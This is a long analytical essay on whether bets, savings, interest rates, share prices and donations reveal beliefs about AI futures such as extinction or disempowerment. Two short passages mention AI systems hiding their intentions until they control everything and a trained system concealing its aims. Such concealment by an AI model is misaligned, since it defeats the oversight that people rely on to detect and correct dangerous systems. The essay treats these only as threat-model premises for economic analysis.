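An engineer and an illustrator both think there is a 50% chance that AI will soon do most office work, and both have Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. The engineer owns shares in an AI company and will have $1 million if this happens and $250,000 if it doesn't. The illustrator will have $50,000 if it happens and $200,000 if it doesn't. An extra dollar if AI does the work is therefore worth a quarter as much to the engineer as an extra dollar if it doesn't, and four times as much to the illustrator. For a small bet that pays out if AI does the work, the engineer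 will pay at most 20 cents per dollar of payout, and the illustrator at most 80 cents.

At a price of 50 cents, the illustrator will want to buy tickets and the engineer will want to sell them. The illustrator is only buying insurance, though an observer might see a sharp disagreement about the future of AI. If they keep trading, their prices will converge until neither gains from another ticket. Both would then give the market price as their fair odds, and that price would be consistent with many pairs of beliefs. Kadane and Winkler obtained some of their most extreme results for a market in this state.

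They also studied lotteries, which work like the earlier choice between a bet on rain and a bet on coin tosses. If an expert has no other stake in the event, the lottery method gives her true credence however much she dislikes risk, while the ticket method does so only as the sums become very small. If she does have another stake, both methods can give the wrong credence. The engineer would be indifferent between $100 if AI takes over office work and a 20 percent chance of $100, so the lottery gives the same wrong answer as the ticket.

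For most questions, an interviewer can look for an expert with no stake in the answer. A meteorologist, for example, usually has no stake in whether it rains. But probably everyone has a stake in whether humans keep control of the world, and the people who know most about AI often also depend on it for their salaries and savings.

### Betting on the approach to disaster

Cowen proposes a bet that pessimists could collect on before the catastrophe. He recommends buying out-of-the-money puts, which are options to sell shares at a price well below today's. They are cheap and become valuable only if share prices fall a long way. He suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them, because most bad scenarios would include a period of alarm in which the options could be sold at a profit. Someone with no use for the profit could give it to people in Somalia, who would have a few better years.

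The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it will kill everyone. On that view, a bet against the market would probably lose money, and it would be pointless if AI did kill everyone. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, adds that the investment advice he has heard from people worried about AI safety is mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. These people and AI enthusiasts both expect AI to be transformative, while an investor who disagreed with both groups would call AI a bubble.

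Other critics reply that AI systems would hide their intentions until they controlled everything, so there would be no period of alarm. Cowen questions this in *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), asking why someone who already sees the danger should think that nobody else will see it as the evidence accumulates. He also notes that if the end comes suddenly, a person who paid for her options out of savings has not lost any spending she would otherwise have enjoyed.

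He has a point against anyone who expects obvious warnings and a market crash but has done nothing to prepare her finances. But her willingness to buy the options measures her credence in a crash she could profit from, which may have little to do with her credence in extinction. Suppose Mara thinks extinction has a 30 percent chance, with a one in ten chance that a crash would come before it. Joan gives extinction 5 percent and is sure a crash would come first. If we ignore crashes with other causes, Joan thinks the options have a 5 percent chance of paying off, and Mara thinks they have a 3 percent chance. Joan therefore has more reason to buy them, even though Mara thinks extinction is six times as likely as Joan does. Cowen's remark about savings doesn't make the options free either, because Mara loses the money she paid for them in every future where humanity survives without a crash.

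Goods that would be useful after a collapse bias estimates of belief in the other direction. If a store of food costs $1,000 and would be worth as much to its owner in a collapse as $50,000 is to her now, buying it makes sense at any credence above 2 percent. If it would be worth as much as $500,000, the threshold falls to 0.2 percent. Someone who stockpiles food may therefore think a collapse very unlikely.

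The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to turn such purchases into a market. In *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a refuge in a mine with years of food and power for forty hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. Anyone could buy a ticket to one of the amateur places for a particular period. A ticket keeps its value until shortly before a disaster, and its price should rise when people think a disaster is more likely.

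The price would also depend on interest rates and on how rich people were. To correct for this, Hanson proposes in *Compare Refuge, Resort*, on Overcoming Bias, that a resort be built near each refuge, with the refuge's spartan living conditions but little of its protection. The disaster indicator is the number of resort tickets that people will exchange for one refuge ticket. Suppose an ordinary stay in either place is worth 1 unit to a buyer. Let q be the chance of a disaster in which the refuge would save her, and L the value she places on being saved. The refuge ticket is then worth 1 + q × L resort tickets to her.

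The exchange rate depends on q × L, the chance of disaster multiplied by the value of being saved, and the rate alone can't separate the two. At a rate of 3 resort tickets, q × L is 2. If being saved is worth 1,000 ordinary stays, the chance of disaster is 0.2 percent, and if it is worth 10,000, the chance is 0.02 percent. Some buyers might not want to outlive nearly everyone they know, and would give up no extra tickets however likely disaster was.

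Hanson's scheme does better at comparing risks, because he would also sell tickets that are valid only if a government adopts some policy. Suppose a refuge ticket costs 3 resort tickets with the policy and 5 without it. Then q × L is 2 and 4 respectively, so the policy halves the chance of disaster, provided that being saved is worth the same either way. *Bets on an Extreme Future* points out that refuge tickets are informative only about disasters in which a shelter would protect people, they would have time to reach it, and its staff would still honour the tickets. An AI system trying to kill every human would presumably search the mines, so ticket prices would probably not measure that risk.

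### Betting on milestones

People can also bet on events that would come earlier and leave everyone able to pay. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on explosive growth against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, counting only humans as persons, is at least 15 percent above its highest level from a year or more earlier in any quarter up to the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the record of the terms, gives the implied probability of MacAskill's side winning as 20 percent.

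For someone with logarithmic utility whose wealth rises by 15 percent along with everyone else's, the break-even credence is 22 percent, so the usual inference is nearly right. It is badly wrong for someone whose AI shares would make her ten times richer, because her break-even credence is 71 percent. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, so their value depends on how much good a dollar would do there. Suppose he would otherwise give his $10,000 stake to the same kind of charity. If a dollar does four times as much good in a world of explosive growth as in one without it, his break-even credence is 6 percent. If it does a quarter as much good because the important decisions have already been made, his break-even credence is 50 percent.

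A single bet can combine states in which money is scarce with states in which it is plentiful. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet in which Caplan pays Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, $5,000 if in any year up to 2044 world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays Caplan $1,000. If money is worth the same to Karnofsky in every state, he breaks even at a credence of 17 percent. If instead his utility is logarithmic and his wealth moves in proportion to world output, the break-even credence depends on how he expects to win. If he thinks he can win only through the fourfold rise in output, a dollar will be worth a quarter as much to him when he wins, and he needs a credence of 44 percent. If he thinks he can win only through the halving, a dollar will be worth twice as much, and 9 percent is enough.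 The bet is void if either man dies, so it does not cover extinction.

Milestone bets give the best evidence of belief when the event would barely change the bettor's circumstances. Few of the events that would make human extinction or disempowerment much more likely meet this condition. Even if a bet perfectly measured the bettor's credence in explosive growth, it would not show how likely they think a catastrophe would be if that growth occurred.

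### Saving for retirement

Critics also infer beliefs from how people manage their money, even without a formal bet. Caplan says he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, which he thinks they would obviously do if they took their view seriously. A milder version of this argument is that someone who pays into a pension can't really expect AI to kill everyone before she retires.

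The usual reply is that people plan for the states in which their plans make a difference. A pension will hardly matter if humanity dies out, but a person without one may be poor if it survives. Saving still means giving up some pleasure now, so a high enough credence in extinction ought to make her save less.

A simple model shows by how much. Suppose a person divides her money between spending now and spending in retirement, has logarithmic utility in each period, and would save half if she were sure to live. If her credence in extinction before retirement is p, the best share to save is

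(1 − p) / (2 − p).

At a credence of 5 percent, the median answer in one version of the AI Impacts question, she should save 49 percent instead of 50. At 30 percent she should save 41 percent, at 50 percent a third, and at 90 percent only 9 percent. The critics are therefore right about someone who claims to be 99 percent sure of doom within ten years but still saves as much as her neighbours for a retirement after that, unless something else explains her saving, such as automatic enrolment in a workplace scheme. For most people who worry about AI, ordinary saving roughly fits their stated credences. Massive borrowing would be reckless for someone who thought she had even a 50 percent chance of having to repay.

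The amount saved also depends on values. If spending in retirement mattered twice as much to the person as spending now, perhaps because she expected AI to leave her without work, then at a credence of 50 percent in extinction she would save exactly half. An observer could not tell her apart from someone who was certain to live and cared equally about both periods. The observer might learn more by watching whether she saves less after becoming more pessimistic. But someone who changes her mind about how powerful AI will be may also change her mind about how rich the survivors will be, and either change could lead her to stop paying into her pension.

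## What market prices say about AI futures

One person's pension contributions reveal little about her beliefs, but the saving and borrowing of millions of people help set interest rates. Some economists therefore look to financial markets for signs that investors expect AI to transform the world or end it. Investors as a group may know more than any single bettor, and they have far more money at stake. But market prices, like private bets, reflect both how likely people think each future is and how much they would value money in it.

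### The price of a dollar in one future

A state price is what people pay today for one dollar delivered only in a given state. Suppose all investors are alike and can trade four tickets, each of which pays $1 in ten years in one of the four AI futures. The price of each ticket is then

state price = credence in the state × value of a dollar there,

where a dollar today has a value of 1 and a later dollar's value allows for the wait. The table shows two groups of investors who would set the same prices.

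| Future | State price | First group: credence × value | Second group: credence × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | $0.70 | 0.70 × 1 | 0.35 × 2 |
| Comfortable disempowerment | $0.075 | 0.15 × 0.5 | 0.25 × 0.3 |
| AI successor world | $0.01 | 0.05 × 0.2 | 0.10 × 0.1 |
| Extinction | $0 | 0.10 × 0 | 0.30 × 0 |

Compared with the first group, the second thinks extinction is three times as likely and human control half as likely. It also expects to need money more if humans keep control. This is the rescaling argument applied to a market, so an observer could not tell which group they were looking at, even with more trading or more accurate prices.

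Dividing each price by the total, $0.785, gives 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 and 0, which economists call risk-neutral probabilities. They equal the investors' credences only if a dollar is worth the same in every state.

No exchange sells tickets on the four futures, but investors can buy government bonds. A bond that pays $1 in ten years whatever happens is equivalent to one ticket of each kind, so here it costs 78.5 cents and earns the buyer about 2.5 percent a year. If investors start to think money is more likely to be worth little to them, the bond's price falls and the interest rate rises. The bond's price is the sum of the four state prices, so investors can't work out the individual prices from it.

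### Why extinction and plenty both raise interest rates

People would have little reason to save if they expected AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that either expectation would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Fewer people would want to lend, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates.

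Suppose an investor lends one more dollar for a year at a real interest rate of r. She gives up a dollar of spending now and, if she survives, gets 1 + r dollars to spend next year. She is lending the right amount when the loss and the expected gain are equal:

m_now = β × S × (1 + r) × m_next.

Here m_now is the value to her of one more dollar this year, and m_next is its average value next year if humanity survives. S is her credence that it will survive. β measures her patience, so a β of 0.99 means that she counts a benefit next year as 99 percent of the same benefit now. With Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, doubling a person's spending halves the value to her of another dollar. If she is sure that her spending will grow at a rate g, the condition becomes

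1 + r = (1 + g) / (β × S).

With a discount factor β of 0.99, no risk of extinction and growth of 2 percent, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If growth rises to 30 percent a year, which Chow and colleagues take as their benchmark for AI that serves human aims, the rate rises to 31 percent. The rate would also be 31 percent if growth stayed at 2 percent and investors saw a 21.5 percent chance of extinction within the year. For small changes, one more percentage point of yearly extinction risk raises the rate by about as much as one more point of growth. An observer who saw a very high rate could not tell whether investors expected rapid growth, expected extinction or had become more impatient. Extinction risk and impatience are indistinguishable here because β and the survival probability S appear only as a product.

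At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6 percent. In an earlier post on the same argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from this that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly mistaken. They had some evidence that growth affects interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next ten years or more. They found almost no evidence on interest rates and existential risk, so they looked at people who learned that they would live longer or die sooner. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases suggest that people invest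 less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that bond investors have thought about extinction.

The argument about growth also has exceptions, which Chow and colleagues discuss. If people care only about how much they have compared with others, growth that enriches everyone equally leaves a dollar as valuable as before and gives nobody a reason to save less. The same is true if AI keeps creating new goods that people badly want. In both cases the prospect of extinction would still raise the interest rate. Uncertainty about growth pushes the interest rate down, because people save more to protect themselves against the states in which they would be poor.

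A normal interest rate could therefore hide considerable fear. Suppose investors see a 1 percent chance of extinction next year and a 1 percent chance of a harsh AI takeover that would halve their spending. If their utility is logarithmic and their spending would otherwise stay the same, a dollar is worth nothing to them in the first case and twice as much as now in the second. Its average value is

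0.98 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 + 0.01 × 2 = 1,

exactly what it would be if they were sure that neither would happen. The two fears cancel, and the interest rate does not change.

The real yield on ten-year US government bonds, which is the yearly return after inflation to someone who holds them until they are repaid, rose from 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 to 2.91 percent on December 2, 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*). Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank suggests that investors may expect an AI-driven productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026) casts doubt on a similar claim, citing earlier research that found only a loose relationship between growth and real rates.

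The rise also has a more ordinary explanation. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links it to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) says that investment in data centres is pushing rates up, although lower housing investment offsets this for now. A company may borrow to build a data centre because it expects good profits, even if neither it nor its lenders expect explosive growth or extinction.

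### Bond yields around AI model releases

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so changes around AI news may be more informative. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at what happened to US government bonds when AI companies released major new models. The paper's July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

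Yields on long-term Treasury bonds, both ordinary and inflation-protected, fell around these dates. At some maturities, ordinary yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

Andrews and Farboodi tested in two main ways whether this could be chance. First, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times, and counted how often yields changed as much as they had around the real dates. Second, they kept the release dates and shifted the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. They also divided the releases by how predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, changed around the same time. The median forecast date for the arrival of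 general AI moved closer for 17 releases and further away for the other 13. The table gives the p-values, corrected for the number of different bonds tested, which measure how often changes this large would occur if releases had no effect.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
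| 17 that brought forecasts closer | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed forecasts back | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter period and for releases that suggested faster progress, but weak for the longer period. Leaving out any one release makes little difference, but leaving out certain pairs or trios can make the result for the 17 releases statistically insignificant.

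The direction of the change is puzzling. If news of faster progress makes people expect more growth or a greater risk of extinction, yields should rise, as Chow and colleagues argue. Instead they fell, mostly around the releases that suggested faster progress.

In the first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi took this at face value. They studied releases from five laboratories in 2023 and 2024, found an average fall of more than 0.12 percentage points, and concluded that the releases had led investors to expect lower growth, to think extreme outcomes less likely, or both. The extreme outcomes were "doom", in which humanity dies out, and "bliss", in which growth is so fast that nothing is scarce. An extra dollar is worthless in either case, so both have the same effect on prices, and Andrews and Farboodi saw no way to tell them apart.

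With the newer data, the same kind of model implies that the average release lowered either the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 percentage points or, if investors' risk aversion is 2, expected growth by 0.049 points a year. (Risk aversion measures how quickly the value of a dollar falls as people get richer. It is 1 for logarithmic utility.) Over 30 releases, these figures add up to 2.93 and 1.47 percentage points, which Andrews and Farboodi call surprisingly large. A fall of 2.93 points would mean that the chance of doom or bliss was at least 2.93 percent a year in November 2022. Yet Chow and colleagues took the low interest rates at the end of that year as evidence that investors considered both outcomes unlikely.

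The 2026 version therefore gives much more space to other explanations. One is that AI makes some people rich and others poor. If owners of AI shares gain while the people who buy safe bonds fear for their wages, the bond buyers will save more, and yields will fall even though the economy is expected to grow faster. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model of this kind by Caleb Maresca. In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, and the interest rate on safe loans falls almost to zero.

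Another possibility is that AI enriches people who save most of what they get. In the economist Ricardo Caballero's model, an AI boom first raises the real interest rate while investors pay for new equipment. If the boom lasts long enough, the economy ends up with more capital, higher wages and a lower rate than before. Neither model requires investors to become less hopeful about growth.

A third explanation is that faster growth would make US government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig point out that growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. But if investors had begun to think a default was less likely, the price of insurance against one should have fallen too, and Andrews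 and Farboodi found no clear change in that price.

The choice of models also affects the result. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one, so the overall effect was close to zero. Since the technology is similar, investors may have been reacting to who would profit from AI. The release dates may also have coincided with other news.

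Andrews and Farboodi can show that the fall in yields around the releases wasn't due only to a change in the chance of doom or bliss, although that chance may have changed too. Consider an ordinary bond and an inflation-protected bond that pay out on the same date. If the chance of extinction before that date rises from 0 to 10 percent and nothing else changes, both bonds lose a tenth of their value and the ratio of their prices stays the same. Around the releases, the ratio changed for bonds with nine or more years to run. The test works because states in which money is worthless don't affect the ratio, but for the same reason the ratio can't be used to estimate how likely those states are.

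### Why AI shares may be expensive

Share prices can mislead in the opposite way, by making an outcome look more likely than investors think it is. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models people who buy AI shares because they fear that AI will make them poorer. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and the outline, and AI agents wrote most of the rest.

In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI. Total consumption rises by 50 percent, but the typical household's share of it halves because most of the gains go to the owners of private AI companies. The household's consumption is therefore 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of what it would otherwise have been. With a risk aversion of 4, the value of one more dollar is proportional to consumption to the power of −4, so after a singularity it is

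0.75⁻⁴ ≈ 3.2

times as high as without one. If the household thinks a singularity has a 1 percent chance, it will pay about as much for a dollar in that state as someone with a credence of 3 percent whose consumption would not change. The same price fits many other credences, depending on how the household expects to fare.

| Household's consumption after a singularity | Value of a dollar there | Credence that fits the same price |
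|---|---|---|
| 50 percent higher | 0.2 | 16% |
| Unchanged | 1 | 3.2% |
| 25 percent lower | 3.2 | 1% |
| 50 percent lower | 16 | 0.2% |

The household can't buy shares in the private AI companies, so it buys public AI shares as partial insurance against a singularity. If one occurs, their dividends grow to 3.2 times their previous level, compared with 1.2 times for other shares. With a 1 percent yearly chance of a singularity and no risk of extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. The household is buying AI shares for protection, but an observer might take this price gap for optimism about AI.

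Extinction risk, by contrast, has little effect on share prices. Suppose one singularity in five kills everyone, leaving a 0.8 percent chance each year of a singularity that people survive. AI shares then cost 20.5 times their dividend and other shares 12.0 times. With the same 0.8 percent chance but no extinction risk, the figures are 21.2 and 12.3. Extinction risk lowers prices slightly because the household discounts all future payments for the chance that nobody will be alive to receive them. A household that ruled out extinction but was slightly less patient would set exactly the same prices.

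### Zero consumption or no consumer

The main text of Chen's paper sets consumption after extinction to zero, which makes a dollar infinitely valuable at that point. With a risk aversion of 4, a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to someone who consumes a tenth of what she does now, and 100 million times as much if she consumes a hundredth. This value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, so the model implies that the household would pay any price for a dollar that arrived when humanity died out. The paper avoids this result by assuming that shares pay nothing after extinction, but infinity times zero is undefined.

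In the preface, Chen lists this among the AI agents' minor mathematical errors and says that consumption after extinction is better treated as undefined than as zero. The distinction matters because a living person with zero consumption would value an extra dollar very highly, whereas after extinction nobody is left to value it. Andrews and Farboodi handle this more cleanly by assuming that, from the date of doom or bliss onwards, nobody's utility depends on what they own. They also assume that investors don't care about payments made after humans have died out. An investor who hoped to leave her money to AI successors would be an exception.

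Treating consumption as undefined after extinction gives extinction a state price of zero, but the last years before it could still affect prices enormously. Suppose investors with a risk aversion of 4 see a 1 percent chance of extinction next year. If extinction would come without warning, the price of a one-year bond falls by 1 percent. But suppose they also see a 1 in 10,000 chance of a year of collapse in which they survive on a tenth of their present consumption. A dollar would be worth 10,000 times as much to them in that year, which offsets its low probability and roughly doubles the bond's price. Investors who agree about the risk of extinction could therefore value the bond very differently because they disagree about how it would happen.

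The utility that the model assigns to extinction has no effect on prices, because investors can't buy anything that would change their consumption after extinction. When the paper considers whether the household would want to stop AI development, it sets this utility to zero. Every level of consumption in the model has negative utility, so extinction counts as better than any life, however rich. Prices can't reveal this oddity, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who used the model to decide whether to build the AI.

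### Assumptions that would let prices reveal beliefs

To get a credence from a state price, an observer has to divide the price by the value of a dollar in that state. He could do this if he knew how much investors expected to consume there, how averse they were to risk, and that their utility function was the same in every state. For example, if Chen's household would lose a quarter of its consumption and had a risk aversion of 4, he could correct the apparent 3 percent to 1 percent. But the third condition is state-independent utility again, applied to consumption instead of money. It would fail if life under AI rule made people enjoy the same consumption half as much.

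He would also need to know whose beliefs he was measuring. Andrews and Farboodi's calculation treats the economy as a single representative investor, which is easiest to justify if markets are complete, meaning people can trade a ticket on every state. In practice nobody sells most of these tickets, and the people who set the price of bonds may have different prospects from those who own AI companies. Even in complete markets, trade would make people agree only on the product of their credence in a state and the value of a dollar to them in that state, as when the engineer and the illustrator traded until their prices matched.

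Studying how prices respond to news avoids some of these problems if the news changes only how likely each state is, and not the value of a dollar in it. A 10 percent rise in a state's price would then mean a 10 percent rise in the credence that it will occur. News about AI rarely meets this condition, since a more capable model may change both the chance of a takeover and how rich the survivors would be. To get numbers from the bond data, Andrews and Farboodi assumed that investors treat growth and the date of doom or bliss as independent, though they acknowledge that more effective AI would probably bring that date closer.

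To infer the risk of extinction from yields, an observer would also have to know how patient investors are. Suppose investors have logarithmic utility and expect growth of 1 percent a year, and nothing else affects the ten-year real yield of 2.91 percent. If their annual discount factor, β, is 0.98, the yield implies no risk of extinction. If β is 0.99, it implies a risk of 0.9 percent a year, or about 8 percent over ten years. If β is 0.999, the ten-year risk is about 16 percent. With β at 0.99, raising risk aversion from 1 to 2 would reduce the implied risk to zero.

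## Recovering beliefs from richer kinds of choice

To infer people's credences from bets or market prices, an observer would need to know what a dollar is worth to those people in each future, which neither bets nor prices show. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have looked for this information in other kinds of choice. Several of their methods give a definite credence in favourable cases, but most of them fail for extinction.

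### Choosing as if the chances were different

The earlier ticket buyer would pay at most 20 cents for a ticket worth $1 in comfortable disempowerment (D). That price fits a credence in D of 0.20 if a dollar is worth the same to her in D as under human control (K), but 0.33 if it is worth half as much in D. To find out which, an observer could ask her to imagine that a fair coin will decide between D and K, and to choose between receiving $100 if D happens and $50 if K happens. If she is indifferent, a dollar in D is worth half as much to her as a dollar in K, because the imagined chances are equal, so her credence in D is 0.33.

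In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind showed that an observer can recover a person's probabilities from her ordinary preferences and what she would prefer under one hypothetical set of probabilities for the states. *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility* (Wakker, 1987) credits the method to them.

*An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, an earlier version by Karni and Schmeidler (1980), requires more of the person choosing. It uses lotteries whose outcomes combine a prize with a state. A football fan might consider a 15 percent chance of watching a match in the stadium in the rain and an 85 percent chance of watching it there in good weather. Before he hears the forecast, he can probably say whether he would prefer this to watching at home with the same chances of rain. But Karni and Schmeidler also require him to compare lotteries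 with different chances of rain, such as one in which he is certain to sit in a wet stadium and one in which he is certain to sit at home while the sun shines. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, who devised the example with dollars and yen, also proved a theorem that uses lotteries over prize and state together.

A consistency axiom connects the imagined choices to the real ones. If two of these lotteries give every state the same chance and differ only in the prizes in one state, the person must prefer one to the other exactly when she prefers the real act with the same prizes. For example, if she would choose a sailing boat over a seat in parliament for the case of D when she imagines the coin toss, she must make the same choice when she goes by her own beliefs.

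Let u(x, s) be the utility of prize x in state s according to her imagined choices. Let w(x, s) be the weight that her real choices give to receiving x in s, which combines her utility with her credence. If she obeys the axiom, then, apart from constants added within a state,

w(x, s) = c(s) × u(x, s),

and her credence in s is c(s) divided by the sum of c over all states. The ticket buyer's real choices give a dollar in D a quarter of the weight of a dollar in K, and her imagined choices give it half the utility. So c is 1 for K and 1/2 for D, and her credence in D is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

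The axiom compares her imagined and real choices only within one state at a time. Suppose she can't picture life under AI rule and answers the imaginary questions as if a dollar would be just as useful there as it is now. She still ranks prizes within each state as she does in real life, so she obeys the axiom, but the observer puts her credence at 0.20. He has to assume that she values money across states the same way when she imagines as when she acts, and none of her real choices support that assumption.

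A more common objection is that nobody can choose between having different beliefs. The ticket buyer can't exchange her credence of 0.33 for one of 0.5, so nobody can check what she would do if she had it. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine a real choice between prizes in different states, but they add that critics have made the same complaint about Savage's constant acts. They also note that people sometimes change the chances themselves. When a traveller with life insurance cancels a flight because of bad weather and goes by land, she alters her chances of dying, and so reveals a preference between two lotteries with different probabilities for the same states. This is a good reply for risks that a person can affect, but few people can do anything comparable about AI rule. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that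 extend beyond choices.

For comfortable disempowerment, imagined choices may still be the most practical of these methods. Unlike bets, they also show how much a person likes a state itself. Asking her whether she would rather be rich in an AI successor world or poor under human control, for example, distinguishes an enthusiast for that world from an opponent.

Extinction is a harder case to handle. In 1973 Peter Fishburn proposed that people compare acts conditional on different events, but his theorem excludes cases in which every consequence of one event is better than every consequence of another. Karni and Schmeidler object that life insurance can be such a case, and extinction is another for anyone who would prefer any life under human control to it. Their own theory allows such cases, but they show that if no prize matters to a person in a state, her credence in that state could be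 any number that is at least 0 and less than 1. Imagined choices can establish that she considers extinction a thousand times worse than poverty. But an observer has no real choice to compare this with, because none of her bets changes what she gets if humanity dies out, so he can find only the relative chances she assigns to the other futures.

Karni and Jean-Yves Jaffray also tried to avoid imaginary choices. Tsakas describes methods they published in 1999, which assume that utility has limits in every state and give estimates that approach the person's true credence as the prizes grow. The prizes would have to be enormous, so in practice the experimenter would either pay a fortune or return to hypothetical money. Assuming that limits exist can't be enough, because rescaling a utility that has limits produces another that has them. The observer must also know how the limits compare across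 states, and someone who enjoyed everything half as much under AI rule would have a lower limit there. Another of their methods first measures how much the person already stands to gain or lose in each state. This would help with the translator who expected AI to make her poor, but not with someone who no longer got any enjoyment from money.

### Influence over the outcome

In 1961, the economist Jacques Drèze proposed that observers study people who can affect the event they are betting on. For example, an archer's arrow will land in the left or the right half of a target. The chance that it lands on the left is 0.8 if she aims left and 0.3 if she aims right. The half it hits determines which of two equally pleasant towns she will spend her prize money in. Everything costs half as much in the town she goes to if the arrow lands on the left, so a dollar is worth twice as much to her in that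 case.

If the sponsor offers $50 for a hit on the left and $100 for a hit on the right, she does not care where she aims. She aims left if the left prize is slightly higher than $50 and right if it is slightly lower. Her aim shows directly which result she would rather have, so her switching point shows that $50 in one town is as good for her as $100 in the other.

The observer can detect a switch in her aim even without watching it, because the rate at which she trades one prize for the other jumps. While she aims left, an extra dollar for a hit on the left is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 to her and an extra dollar for a hit on the right is worth 0.2, a ratio of 8. While she aims right, those dollars are worth 0.6 and 0.7, a ratio of about 0.86.

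The rescaling argument fails here because it would have to work for both ways of aiming at once. An observer who multiplies the chance of a hit on the left by a and the chance of a hit on the right by b needs the new chances to add up to 1 in each case:

0.8a + 0.2b = 1

0.3a + 0.7b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, which leaves her credences unchanged. If she could aim only left, the second equation would disappear and there would be infinitely many solutions, such as a = 0.5 and b = 3.

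In Baccelli's general version, with n states, the person must be able to bring about n linearly independent sets of probabilities, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others. For the four AI futures, she would need four. Baccelli assumes that influencing the outcome is no extra burden to her, however she does it, and that the value of a prize in a given state does not depend on which act she chose. If the effort is a burden, her influence may not show at all, as with the manager and her project.

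In *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, Mononen says that Drèze's and Baccelli's theorems are both incorrect as stated. He objects to Baccelli's because an observer can often assign different probabilities to the same act. If an act yields utilities of 0, 5 and 10 in three states, its expected utility is 5 with probabilities of 1/3 each, and also with 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. He objects to Drèze's because it isn't restricted to the smallest set of probabilities that fits the choices. Neither objection affects the archer's case, which is covered by a corrected theorem of Mononen's.

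Drèze concluded that the probability of an event "can be defined precisely only when that probability is chosen by the decision-maker". Tsakas notes that this condition excludes anything that has already happened. For example, nobody can influence whether an AI company has already trained a system that hides its aims, though people can have definite opinions about it.

### What a donation to AI safety shows

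People who give money to AI safety research are trying to influence the outcome. Let p be a donor's credence in a catastrophe, such as extinction, without her gift. Let e be the fraction of that risk she thinks the gift would remove, and V the difference in utility between the catastrophe and the future she would otherwise expect. If preventing the catastrophe is her only motive, the gift is worth making when

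p × e × V

is greater than what the money is worth to her. The table shows four donors who would all just be willing to give $1,000, which each of them values at 1 unit.

| Credence in catastrophe | Share of the risk the gift removes | Units of utility at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 100 million |
| 0.10 | 1 in 1 million | 10 million |
| 0.50 | 1 in 5 million | 10 million |
| 0.50 | 1 in 50 million | 100 million |

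The observer can't tell from the gift whether a donor is pessimistic about AI, cares a great deal about future generations, or has unusual faith in the research. A refusal to give is equally hard to interpret, because someone certain of doom may think nothing will help.

A donation has one advantage over a bet, which is that the donor doesn't need a use for money after extinction. She is motivated by how bad extinction would be. If she gives only to prevent it, her credence in it must be above zero, even though she would pay nothing for a ticket that pays out when it happens.

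Comparing two donations removes some of the unknowns. Suppose that for the same price she could eliminate either the risk of extinction from AI or the risk from an asteroid that astronomers give a 2 percent chance of killing everyone. If she thinks both kinds of extinction are equally bad, the stake V is the same on both sides and cancels, so choosing to eliminate the AI risk implies that her credence in extinction from AI is above 2 percent. An observer could vary the asteroid risk until she is indifferent, at which point that risk equals her credence.

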